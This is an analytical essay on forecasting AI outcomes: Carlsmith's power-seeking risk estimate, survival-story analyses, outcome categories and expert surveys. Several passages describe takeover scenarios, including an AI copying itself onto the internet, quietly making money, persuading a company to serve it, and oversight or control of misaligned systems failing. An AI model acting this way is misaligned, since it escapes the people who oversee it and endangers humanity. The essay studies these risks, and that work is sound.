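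People who reviewed Carlsmith's draft disagreed about how easily society could correct such failures. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought the correction would come mostly from competition, which already restrains powerful countries and companies whose aims differ from everyone else's. He expected other AI systems to help defend against a rogue one, and thought the US Navy could intercept its chip shipments if necessary. Carlsmith replied that although no single human has taken over the world, chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a whole.

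Carlsmith also pointed out that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that society would correct every power grab short of world takeover. An AI system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, or talk a company into working for it, and Carlsmith thought this could simply join the "background set of many problems that the world is dealing with". Even if many such problems persisted, his headline estimate wouldn't include them if they didn't add up to permanent disempowerment.

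### How firm the numbers are

Carlsmith told readers to treat all of this as very tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The branch probabilities are at least as unstable. He also worried that his picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with, like him, had chosen to work on the problem because they were concerned about it.

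Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can make the total too low. People may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and so underestimate the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. As a check, Carlsmith wrote a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives a similar total of about 4.6%. But this version gives much less detail about the outcomes that end short of catastrophe. It assigns 18.2% to cases where the first two premises hold and the third fails, which combines worlds where little goes wrong with worlds that suffer trillion-dollar failures.

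The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long software projects and solving mathematical research problems that people had failed to solve for decades. It is debatable whether any of them fully meets the APS definition, but 35% seems far too high for the chance that nobody can build such a system by 2070. Carlsmith doubted the incentives mainly because specialised tools might do the useful work without planning agents. Companies now compete to sell agents, which weakens that doubt.

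If premise 1 is certain and the others stay the same, the chance of catastrophe rises to 7.9%. Contained trillion-dollar failures rise to 12.5%, and worlds where alignment isn't much harder rise to 48%. If premise 2 is also certain, the three figures become 9.9%, 15.6% and 60%. These figures assume that early arrival doesn't affect the later premises, but it probably does. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that 50 years is a long time to make progress.

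Carlsmith gave no new probabilities for the premises when he raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the chance of AI destroying the entire future of the human species was in the double digits, again without giving a breakdown.

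Without updated probabilities for each premise, Carlsmith's new estimate of "over 10%" hardly constrains the probability of a trillion-dollar failure that is contained. If he became certain of the first two premises, and so more confident that APS systems are coming, his estimate would rise to about 10%, leaving 15.6% for contained failures. If he kept his original numbers but doubled premise 5 to 80%, because he was less confident in society's ability to recover from such failures, the estimate would also be about 10%, but only 2.7% would be left for contained ones.

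### Other people's answers to the same premises

Several reviewers of the report gave probabilities for all six premises, as did a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In their final median answers, from May 2023, the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive (80%), that incentives would be strong (90%) and that alignment would be much harder (58%). But they gave only 25% to trillion-dollar failures, 5% to permanent disempowerment after such failures, and 40% to that disempowerment being a catastrophe.

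The table shows the same calculation for their answers and those of three reviewers: Aschenbrenner, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. It leaves out disempowerment that isn't a catastrophe, because its probability is below 1% in every case.

| Who | Existential catastrophe | Trillion-dollar failures, no permanent disempowerment | Chain ends before any such failures |
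|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 86.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 0.2% | 9.9% | 89.6% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 4.2% | 94.8% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 2.3% | 53.2% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.0045% | over 99.99% |

By this calculation, the superforecasters gave catastrophe about one twenty-fifth of the probability that Carlsmith did, but they gave slightly more probability to contained trillion-dollar failures. They were about as worried as he was that AI systems would do tremendous damage, but far more confident that humanity would survive and keep its power. Comparing only the headline estimates would wrongly suggest that they expected a much calmer future.

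Kokotajlo, by contrast, gives a 95% chance that the trillion-dollar failures, once they begin, end in permanent disempowerment. That leaves at most 5% for a damaged world that recovers, which is close to the all-or-nothing view, at least for futures where those failures happen.

None of these products exactly matches a considered overall judgement. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 1%, compared with 0.2% from multiplying their premises, and Kokotajlo gave 65%, compared with 43.5%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from multiplying medians, since the middle answer for each premise can come from a different person. Both gaps also fit the suspicion that long chains of premises lower estimates. Whatever the cause, the branch sizes are a rough guide to how these forecasters think and are not precise to the decimal.

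Thorstad gave premise 3 only a one in a thousand chance. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the risk model needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and seek it, and that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes a version strong enough. If he is right, nearly all the probability leaves the chain in its first three steps, and we can learn almost nothing about the future from the premises, because they were never meant to distinguish a flourishing world without power-seeking AI from a miserable one.

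### Starting from survival instead

Three philosophers have worked from the other end. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years. They find four main possibilities and a serious difficulty with each:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful. The difficulty is that capabilities have improved quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind them.
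- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country and company would have to give up the benefits, and each has a reason to keep racing.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, and human attempts to control the systems, make conflict likely.
- **Oversight.** Some of the systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Even tiny risks of failure add up over thousands of years, and new capabilities will sometimes get ahead of the methods for controlling them.

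Humanity is doomed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. If each has a 50% chance of working, doom has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They give the numbers for several invented characters, and the same exit calculation shows where each character's survival comes from:

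| Ending | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 9% | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| Alignment | 0.9% | 12.5% | 36% | 8.1% |
| Oversight | 0.09% | 6.25% | 14.4% | 7.3% |
| Doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist gives each survival story the same chance of working if the earlier ones fail, but the technical plateau gets half of the total probability and oversight only 6.25%. This difference comes from the order of the list, because a world that would have survived in two ways counts only under whichever is listed first. Carlsmith's branches also depend on order, though his premises mostly follow the sequence in which events would happen.

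The strong optimist puts the probability of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at about 34%, so the optimist thinks survival is roughly three times likelier. The paper says 6,561 times, but that is the ratio of their probabilities of doom. The mistake doesn't affect the doom figures, but it shows how easily people focus on the probability of doom and overlook the probability of survival.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's position is unreasonable and that doom has a probability of at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus occurs. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so alignment or oversight must succeed more than 75% of the time to keep the overall probability of doom below 5%.

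They count extinction as doom, along with a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of autonomy so complete that humans can't make meaningful choices. They don't count AI systems holding political control over people who still run their own private lives, so some AI takeovers are survival stories.

Even the more familiar stories can be grim. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are among the most likely causes of a ban. In their example, a safety device saves a small city from an AI system in 2030, so no ban follows, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If humanity instead survives because an accident led to a ban, the city may be gone. The strictest bans they consider would outlaw machine learning or even programming languages. Such a world would be safe from AI, but Carlsmith thinks civilisation will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally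 capable, to get anywhere near its full potential. If so, a permanent plateau of either sort leads to a mediocre outcome at best.

Dung, a philosopher who has built his own argument for AI doom, objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that the four stories may not cover every future without doom. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control. Humanity survives because the other systems would oppose any that tried to take over. No plateau has occurred, the systems aren't all aligned, and nobody oversees them in any ordinary sense.

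Cappelen and colleagues treated this kind of stalemate as a limiting case of oversight. They also suggested that readers could add a fifth category for other survival stories. Dung doesn't think either move solves the problem, because people estimating probabilities may never have thought of a scenario that a category covers by definition, and nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of "everything I haven't thought of". Estimates of survival will therefore tend to be too low, and estimates of doom too high.

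Carlsmith had already questioned whether humans would be safe in such a stalemate. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, he imagined powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems hold one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them, and he expects people to lose power anyway. For Dung's example to count as survival, rivalry between the systems must protect humans as well as the systems themselves, and even then people would depend on a balance of power they couldn't control.

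Dung proposes using both methods to bound the probability of doom. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it may miss ways to survive, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it may miss ways to be destroyed. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would be wrong. The bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them, though, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of how the layers of safety depend on one another, someone with no opinion about them should expect a higher chance of doom than first appears.

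The existing estimates can't be combined into a range for the remainder either. Carlsmith looks only as far as 2070 and counts only one route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count AI rule as survival if people keep their personal freedom. A range would require new estimates of the same event over the same period.

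## Choosing categories for the remaining outcomes

Carlsmith's branches, like the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, sort futures by how they avoid catastrophe. Sorting them by how good they are requires a standard, and people use two. One is how people's lives compare with today's. The other is the share of attainable value that a future realises, where 100% is roughly the best future humanity could have had.

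Comparing an outcome with today's world often gives a different result from comparing it with what people could have achieved. A rich, peaceful world where everyone lives to 120 is much better than today's, but it is mediocre by the second comparison if its people could have had something ten times better and never pursued it. A decade of mass unemployment and cyberattacks would be worse than today for most people alive, yet a great future could follow it.

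| | Most of the attainable value is realised in the long run | Little of it is realised |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives in the coming decades are better than today's** | AI cures most diseases, people share the new wealth, and later generations keep improving on it | A comfortable world settles down and never attempts anything more |
| **Lives in the coming decades are worse than today's** | A decade of unemployment and cyberattacks leads to reforms, and then to a great future | A surveillance state takes over and outlasts every attempt to reform it |

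In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord illustrates the difference with a graph that has time on the horizontal axis and the value of humanity at each moment on the vertical axis. The height of the curve in 2035 is how well things are going that year, and the area under the whole curve is the value of the entire future. That area equals the average height multiplied by how long humanity lasts.

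A bad decade can have little effect on total value over time, as some invented numbers show. Suppose today's world is worth 1 unit a year and the best attainable future is worth 10 units a year for a million years, or 10 million in total. If the first decade of that future is instead worth minus 5 units a year, the loss is 150 units, or 0.0015% of the total. A civilisation that stays at 2 units a year for the full million years is always twice as good as today's, but it achieves only 20% of the best possible total.

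On many moral views, Ord's height rises with the number of people as well as the quality of their lives. He says there is much disagreement about how to value a larger population. His method also requires that value add up over time, and it leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as unbreakable rules.

*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* makes a similar distinction for disasters. The first measure is the expected number of current lives, which the chapter attributes to policymakers, and the second is the expected number of current and future lives. Both equal 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if humanity soon goes extinct. A disaster that kills a quarter of the population lowers the first measure to 0.75. The second falls to 0.75 only if the loss is permanent, and would be close to 1 if the population fully recovered.

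### Seven bins, from strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, published one of the few sets of categories that range from the best outcome to the worst. Several categories refer to the reachable universe, the part we could get to before running into physical limits or the borders of an alien civilisation.

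- Strong utopia realises at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- Weak utopia loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans.
- Pretty good is worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious meh is worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience.
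- Unconscious meh has the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

Bensinger asked Soares for the odds of each bin in four scenarios. The table omits the one in which an alien species arrives tomorrow and takes over, because it has little bearing on a doom estimate. Dividing each of Soares's odds by the total for its scenario converts it to a percentage. In the scenario without superintelligence, the odds add up to 33, so 14 becomes 14/33, or 42%.

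| Bin | Humans build superintelligence and align it | Humans never build it: odds | The same odds as percentages | Humans build it misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | nearly everything | 1 | 3% | about 0% |
| Weak utopia | very little | 5 | 15% | about 0% |
| Pretty good | very little | 7 | 21% | about 0% |
| Conscious meh | very little | 5 | 15% | about 10% |
| Unconscious meh | very little | 14 | 42% | about 90% |
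| Weak dystopia | very little | 1 | 3% | about 0% |
| Strong dystopia | very little | about 0 | about 0% | about 0% |

Soares called these numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". Still, the two scenarios with superintelligence clearly illustrate the all-or-nothing view. For someone who gives alignment a 40% chance and misalignment 60%, Soares's odds imply about 40% for strong utopia, 54% for unconscious meh and 6% for conscious meh. Almost all of the probability outside the misaligned cases goes to strong utopia.

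Part of that result comes from how Soares and Bensinger described the scenarios. They define alignment as solving every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want. By that definition, a system that faithfully obeys a cruel dictator is misaligned. But Soares's 90% seems to refer to systems that accidentally turn the universe into a wasteland, and a dictator would presumably keep at least some people alive.

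The middle scenario is hypothetical, since Soares doesn't think it plausible that humans will never build superintelligence. To make it work, he had to imagine that we live in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us. He also gave an 80% chance that aliens, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence, so most of the spread in that column depends on what aliens value. He put 30 of those 80 points on misaligned AI built by aliens. If such AI leaves an unconscious universe as often as misaligned AI built by humans would, it accounts for 27 of the 42 points in the unconscious-universe bin. He thought humans left to themselves would probably do fine.

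One commenter was surprised by Soares's confidence about misaligned AI and instead gave 10% to conscious meh, 60% to unconscious meh and 30% to weak dystopia. Before allowing for other people's opinions, the commenter would have split the 90% about evenly between unconscious meh and weak dystopia. The commenter reasoned that developers often train AI systems on targets that mean something to humans, such as predicting what people will do, but aren't what humans really want. A superintelligence that pushed such a target to extremes might fill the universe with something recognisable and horrible. Another participant replied that far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones would fit such a target, because a conscious mind only works if a great many details are right.

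Both would call all of these outcomes doom, so their disagreement doesn't affect a headline estimate. It does greatly affect how bad they expect doom to be, since only the commenter gives a substantial chance to a universe worse than an empty one.

### Near-best and mostly-great futures

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use only the second yardstick and put it on a numerical scale. Extinction is worth 0 if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. They define the best feasible future, worth 1, as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by somebody much better informed than we are. A near-best future is worth more than 0.9 and a mostly-great future more than 0.5.

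To find the value of some other future, imagine a choice between having it for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The future's value is whatever *p* makes the two equally good:

v(future) = p, where the future for certain is exactly as good as a p chance of the best and a 1 − p chance of extinction

If a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than the certainty of a comfortable world, then the comfortable world is worth less than 0.5, so it isn't mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a person can think the gamble is better and still think it would be wrong to take it on everyone's behalf.

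The 50% line is convenient for dividing the remaining outcomes, because a mostly-great future that lasts is the same thing as a flourishing outcome. The line has no special moral importance. Raising a future's value from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55, though only the second change crosses the line.

These thresholds don't match the seven bins. A future worth 0.92 is near-best for Moorhouse and MacAskill but only weak utopia for Soares and Bensinger. The lower edge of weak utopia might fall well below 0.5, since Soares thinks ordinary humans would do drastically worse than a friendly superintelligence could. Adding the probabilities of the two utopias and calling the total "flourishing" may therefore include many futures that aren't mostly-great.

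The same future can also fall into different categories under different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" confined to the solar system, with a hundred billion people alive at a time, all wonderfully happy and free. War is gone, nature is restored, and there is hardly any suffering among animals or digital beings. For illustration, they value this world at 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing with the resources a civilisation uses well, and at 0.8 on views where value has a ceiling that a modest civilisation can get near. More facts about this world would not settle whether it is mostly-great or nearly worthless compared with the best future.

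Soares and Bensinger also left the definition of value to the reader. Someone who asked which definition to use when filling in the seven bins was told to use their own. Two people could therefore give identical percentages but expect quite different futures.

### Where zero lies

| Scale | What counts as zero | What falls below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lives compared with today's | no change from today | any future where lives get worse |
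| The seven bins | an empty reachable universe | the two dystopias |
| Forethought | extinction with no valuable successor | futures worse than extinction |
| Expected number of lives | extinction | nothing, because a number of lives can't be negative |

Even the scales in the second and third rows can classify the same outcome differently. If humanity dies out and kind aliens later settle the part of the universe we could have reached, the result could fall as high as one of the utopias in Soares's bins, but it counts as extinction on the other scale.

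The position of zero matters when averaging outcomes. Suppose a future has an even chance of being worth 0.9 or minus 0.5, with extinction at 0. The average is 0.2. On a scale that stops at zero, the bad outcome would count as 0 and the average would be 0.45, more than twice as high. On a scale that runs from 0 for the worst feasible future to 1 for the best, the average would be 0.6 (if the worst is minus 1 on the original scale), which looks even better but is only 0.1 above the score for extinction.

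Averaging across moral views is harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three views, one of which values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and the other two at 0.8. With extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, common-sense utopia averages about 0.53 and only just counts as mostly-great. But the value of the worst feasible future also differs. It is minus 1 on two of the views and minus 10,000 on the third, which is one of the two that value common-sense utopia at 0.8. Rescaling every view to have the same distance from worst to best leaves that third view almost no room for differences between good futures. Averaging the rescaled values, and then setting extinction back to 0 and the best future to 1, lowers common-sense utopia to 0.40.

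The difference between 0.53 and 0.40 doesn't reflect any change in the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both of these methods implausible because the result depends on how large the universe is. The methods they prefer give more weight to the view that assigns 0.0001, which would also lower the figure below 0.53. Anyone who reports the "average value of the future" therefore needs to state where they set zero and how they combined moral views. Giving the probability of each category separately, under one stated view, avoids most of these problems.

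### What a usable set of categories needs

Every future should fit exactly one category. Near-best futures are also mostly-great, so somebody who gives 5% to near-best and 20% to mostly-great has accounted for 20% of the probability, not 25%. The seven bins instead leave a possible gap around consciousness. A single inhabited solar system in an otherwise empty universe contains a lot of conscious experience by our standards but very little relative to the size of the universe, so it could fit either "meh" bin or fall between them.

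Mixing causes with outcomes also leads to overlaps. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts the possibilities into five scenarios. In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, civilisation recognisably continues, for better or worse. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, it is transformed or destroyed. Aaronson and Barak meant these as extreme cases and didn't try to cover everything. But AI-Fizzle describes what happens to the technology, and a world where AI fizzles could be peaceful or in ruins.

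Categories need a date as well, since a world can move from one to another, as Aaronson and Barak accept. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) supplies one by asking forecasters which world will hold on 1 January 2050. By mid-2025 the forecast, with 230 people taking part, was:

- Futurama, 27.1%
- AI-Dystopia, 24.7%
- Singularia, 20%
- Paperclipalypse, 16.5%
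- AI-Fizzle, 11.8%

If Paperclipalypse is the doom event, Singularia makes up about 24% of the remainder and AI-Dystopia about 30%. Those shares describe 2050 only.

The second yardstick, the value of the whole future, is hard to date because nobody can add up that value in 2050 or 2100. Forecasters can instead estimate whether something will have happened by then that determines how good the future will be. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) takes this approach to survival, which it dates to 2100. Many worlds would reach 2100 with their future still undetermined, and they need their own category. Sorting them by expected value would hide important differences, because a world with an even chance of the best future or extinction has an expected value of 0.5, the same as a world certain to end up half as good as the best. MacAskill calls the most hopeful kind of undetermined world "viatopia",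 where existential risk is very low and society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

An outcome's category can also depend on whose welfare counts. One animal advocate imagined a 5% chance of doom and a 5% chance of a world that is great for every sentient being. Much of the 90% in between could be fine for humans and terrible for farmed animals, if AI makes factory farming more efficient and harder to abolish. Counting animals can also make "better than today" a much lower standard than it sounds. Forethought puts the number of animals living in misery at tens of billions a year, and suggests that this alone may make today's world no better overall than it was centuries ago.

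Digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, could outnumber both humans and animals. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to suppose that somebody creates the first one by 2040, and to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years later, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% of the experts expected negative net welfare, which is a share of respondents rather than a probability. If those experts are right, a world where humans prosper could still be a bad one when the welfare of digital minds is included.

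Even after deciding whose wellbeing counts, we still have to decide how to add it up. A future might contain vast numbers of happy digital beings that each run for one short task and then stop. If the value of a population is its total wellbeing, this future could be excellent. On critical-level views, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so the same future might be worse than extinction.

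Finally, the categories have to show which outcomes the headline estimate already covers. Categories based on an outcome's value seldom match the event being estimated. Suppose the "unconscious meh" category has a 30% probability, with 25 percentage points from AI takeover and 5 from an engineered pandemic. Both causes leave the universe equally empty, but an estimate of AI takeover covers only the 25 points, and the other 5 stay in the remainder. The category therefore has to be split by cause before the headline estimate is subtracted.

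MacAskill's definition of survival can differ greatly from ordinary usage. In a supplement with the economist Philip Trammell, he counts a future as survival unless something has practically guaranteed that its value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Some AI takeovers and human coups therefore count as survival, and so do futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. MacAskill and Trammell concede that this can be unintuitive, but they couldn't find a better division. The definition also excludes some futures that most people would call survival. On the view that values common-sense utopia at 0.01%, a world that locked in that utopia for ever would count as not having survived.

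The categories flourishing, mediocre and troubled can meet these requirements with a few additions. After removing the headline event, a forecaster can set aside existential catastrophes from other causes and pick a date. A world is troubled if serious harm is still going on at that date. Otherwise, it is flourishing if it is set to realise more than half the attainable value, mediocre if it is set to realise less, and undecided if it could still go either way. A world with the thousand-year dictatorship from the dispute over Christiano's numbers is troubled if the date is 2100, but flourishing if the date is a million years away and an excellent civilisation has followed the dictatorship. A forecaster who cares about both dates can give one split for each.

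## What people answer when asked for the whole range of outcomes

Surveys of AI researchers are the main exception to the habit of publishing one number. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. It ran its latest survey in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, described the results as "coming soon", but they don't seem to have come out yet, so the latest published answers are from October 2023.

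*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. It then asked how positive or negative HLMI's overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run", and respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of impact. Because respondents were told to assume HLMI will exist, their answers leave out any future in which it never does.

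AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and offered to pay them to take part. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part, and 2,704 answered this question. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong, gives the medians and the means. The last column below leaves out "extremely bad" and rescales the other means to add up to 100%.

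| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median | Mean | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% | 25% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | not in the remainder |
| Total | 75% | 100% | 100% |

If only "extremely bad" outcomes count as doom, the mean answers leave 91% for other outcomes. "Extremely good" makes up about a quarter of that (23 of the 91 percentage points), and the three middle outcomes make up the rest.

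The medians add to only 75% because each is the middle answer to a separate item, and different people can give those middle answers. Suppose three people divide their probability among good, middling and bad outcomes. Ann gives 80%, 10% and 10%, Ben gives 10%, 80% and 10%, and Cat gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Each person's answers add to 100%, but the median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add to 30%. The survey's medians aren't one person's view either, so dividing the median 10% by 95% wouldn't give a typical view of the remainder. The 10% median does show that at least half of the respondents gave "extremely good" 10% or less. The mean is more than twice as high because a minority gave that outcome far more.

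The means depend on whether we rescale the answers before or after averaging them. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both give "extremely good" 20%, but the optimist gives "extremely bad" 0% and the pessimist gives it 80%. If we exclude "extremely bad" and rescale each person's answers, "extremely good" gets 20% from the optimist and 100% from the pessimist, an average of 60%. If we average their answers before rescaling, as in the table, "extremely good" gets 20% out of 60%, or a third. This method gives less weight to the pessimist's view of a world without catastrophe, because the pessimist thought such a world unlikely. That is reasonable for predicting what that world would be like, since avoiding catastrophe would be some evidence that the optimist was right. It's less suitable for describing what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so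 anyone can calculate each respondent's share.

### Whether individuals expect a range

An average can look evenly spread even if no respondent's view is. If 23% of respondents had been certain of an extremely good outcome, 29% certain of a good one, and so on down the list, the means would have been the same.

Most respondents were much less certain than that. In a 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. One respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

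We can't tell from the 64% how many people hold the all-or-nothing view, because it would include both somebody who gave 50% to each extreme and nothing to the middle and somebody who gave 1% to each extreme and 98% to the middle.

### A second question about the same catastrophe

The same survey also asked each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers were 5% or 10%, close to the 5% median for "extremely bad". But the means ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, well above the 9% mean for "extremely bad". The mean probability left for all other outcomes is therefore 91% based on the "extremely bad" question and about 81% to 86% based on the other three, although the same pool of people answered in the same sitting.

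Grace and colleagues stress how close the medians are, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or severe disempowerment. The gap between the means could have several causes. Respondents may give extinction less probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four other answers on the same screen. Some may also think that humans could lose most of their power without this being extremely bad, in which case part of the 18% for "on balance bad" covers outcomes that other people would call catastrophes.

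Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea. The lower mean on the five-part question gives them some support, since that question offers an extremely good outcome alongside the extremely bad one. The choice of question changes the make-up of the remainder only a little, though. If "extremely good" keeps its 23%, using the higher means from the extinction questions raises its share of the remainder from 25% to between 27% and 29%.

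### What changed between 2012 and 2023

In the early 1970s, long before these surveys, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes that poll and reports one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, which asked for probabilities across five outcomes much like those in the later surveys. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, requiring only that it carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They labelled the worst outcome "existential catastrophe", where the later surveys give human extinction as an example. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied (31%). The table gives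 the mean answers for the two extreme outcomes and the same rescaled share as before.

| Group | Replied | Extremely good | Extremely bad | "Extremely good" as a share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% | 37% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 31% | 6% | 33% |
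| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 18% | 29% |

Attendees of the conferences on general intelligence gave catastrophe the highest probability of any group, but they were also the most hopeful about the remaining outcomes. They made up over 40% of the replies, so their answers substantially raised the overall mean for catastrophe, which was 18%. The most-cited authors gave 8%, much closer to the 9% that AI Impacts found in its far larger sample a decade later.

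AI Impacts began its survey series in 2016 with researchers who had published at two leading conferences. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey, and 524 of 2,652 people responded. Zhang's team changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and much of the other wording, so AI Impacts warned in *2022 AI expert survey results* against comparing most of the answers directly. A member of the 2019 team replied that they had asked people who also answered in 2016 exactly the same question as before.

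| Survey | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 (different team and wording) | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the median for "extremely good" halved, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. A reader who followed only the doom figure would have concluded that researchers' views hadn't changed.

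Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The mean for "extremely good" also fell slightly, so the outcomes in between gained. AI Impacts had expanded its survey from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample.

These views may well have changed again since 2023. The respondents thought AI would need 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but AI systems were already doing so by late 2026. Views on policy seem to have shifted too. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers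 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing the answers doesn't show how large the shift was.

### Shares of people in the 2026 expert panel

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive impact.

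These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose the 57.5% of experts who expect a positive impact are each 55% sure of it, and the rest think it 45% likely. The average probability of a positive impact is then about 51%. If the optimists are instead 95% sure and the rest stay at 45%, the average rises to about 74%. The published share would be 57.5% in both cases, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the chance of a bad outcome.

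The panel's other answers show that people can expect a positive impact overall and still expect serious losses. Although 72.7% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The 57.5% who expected a positive impact overall and the 68.4% who expected worse relationships add to about 126%, so if the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them must have expected both.

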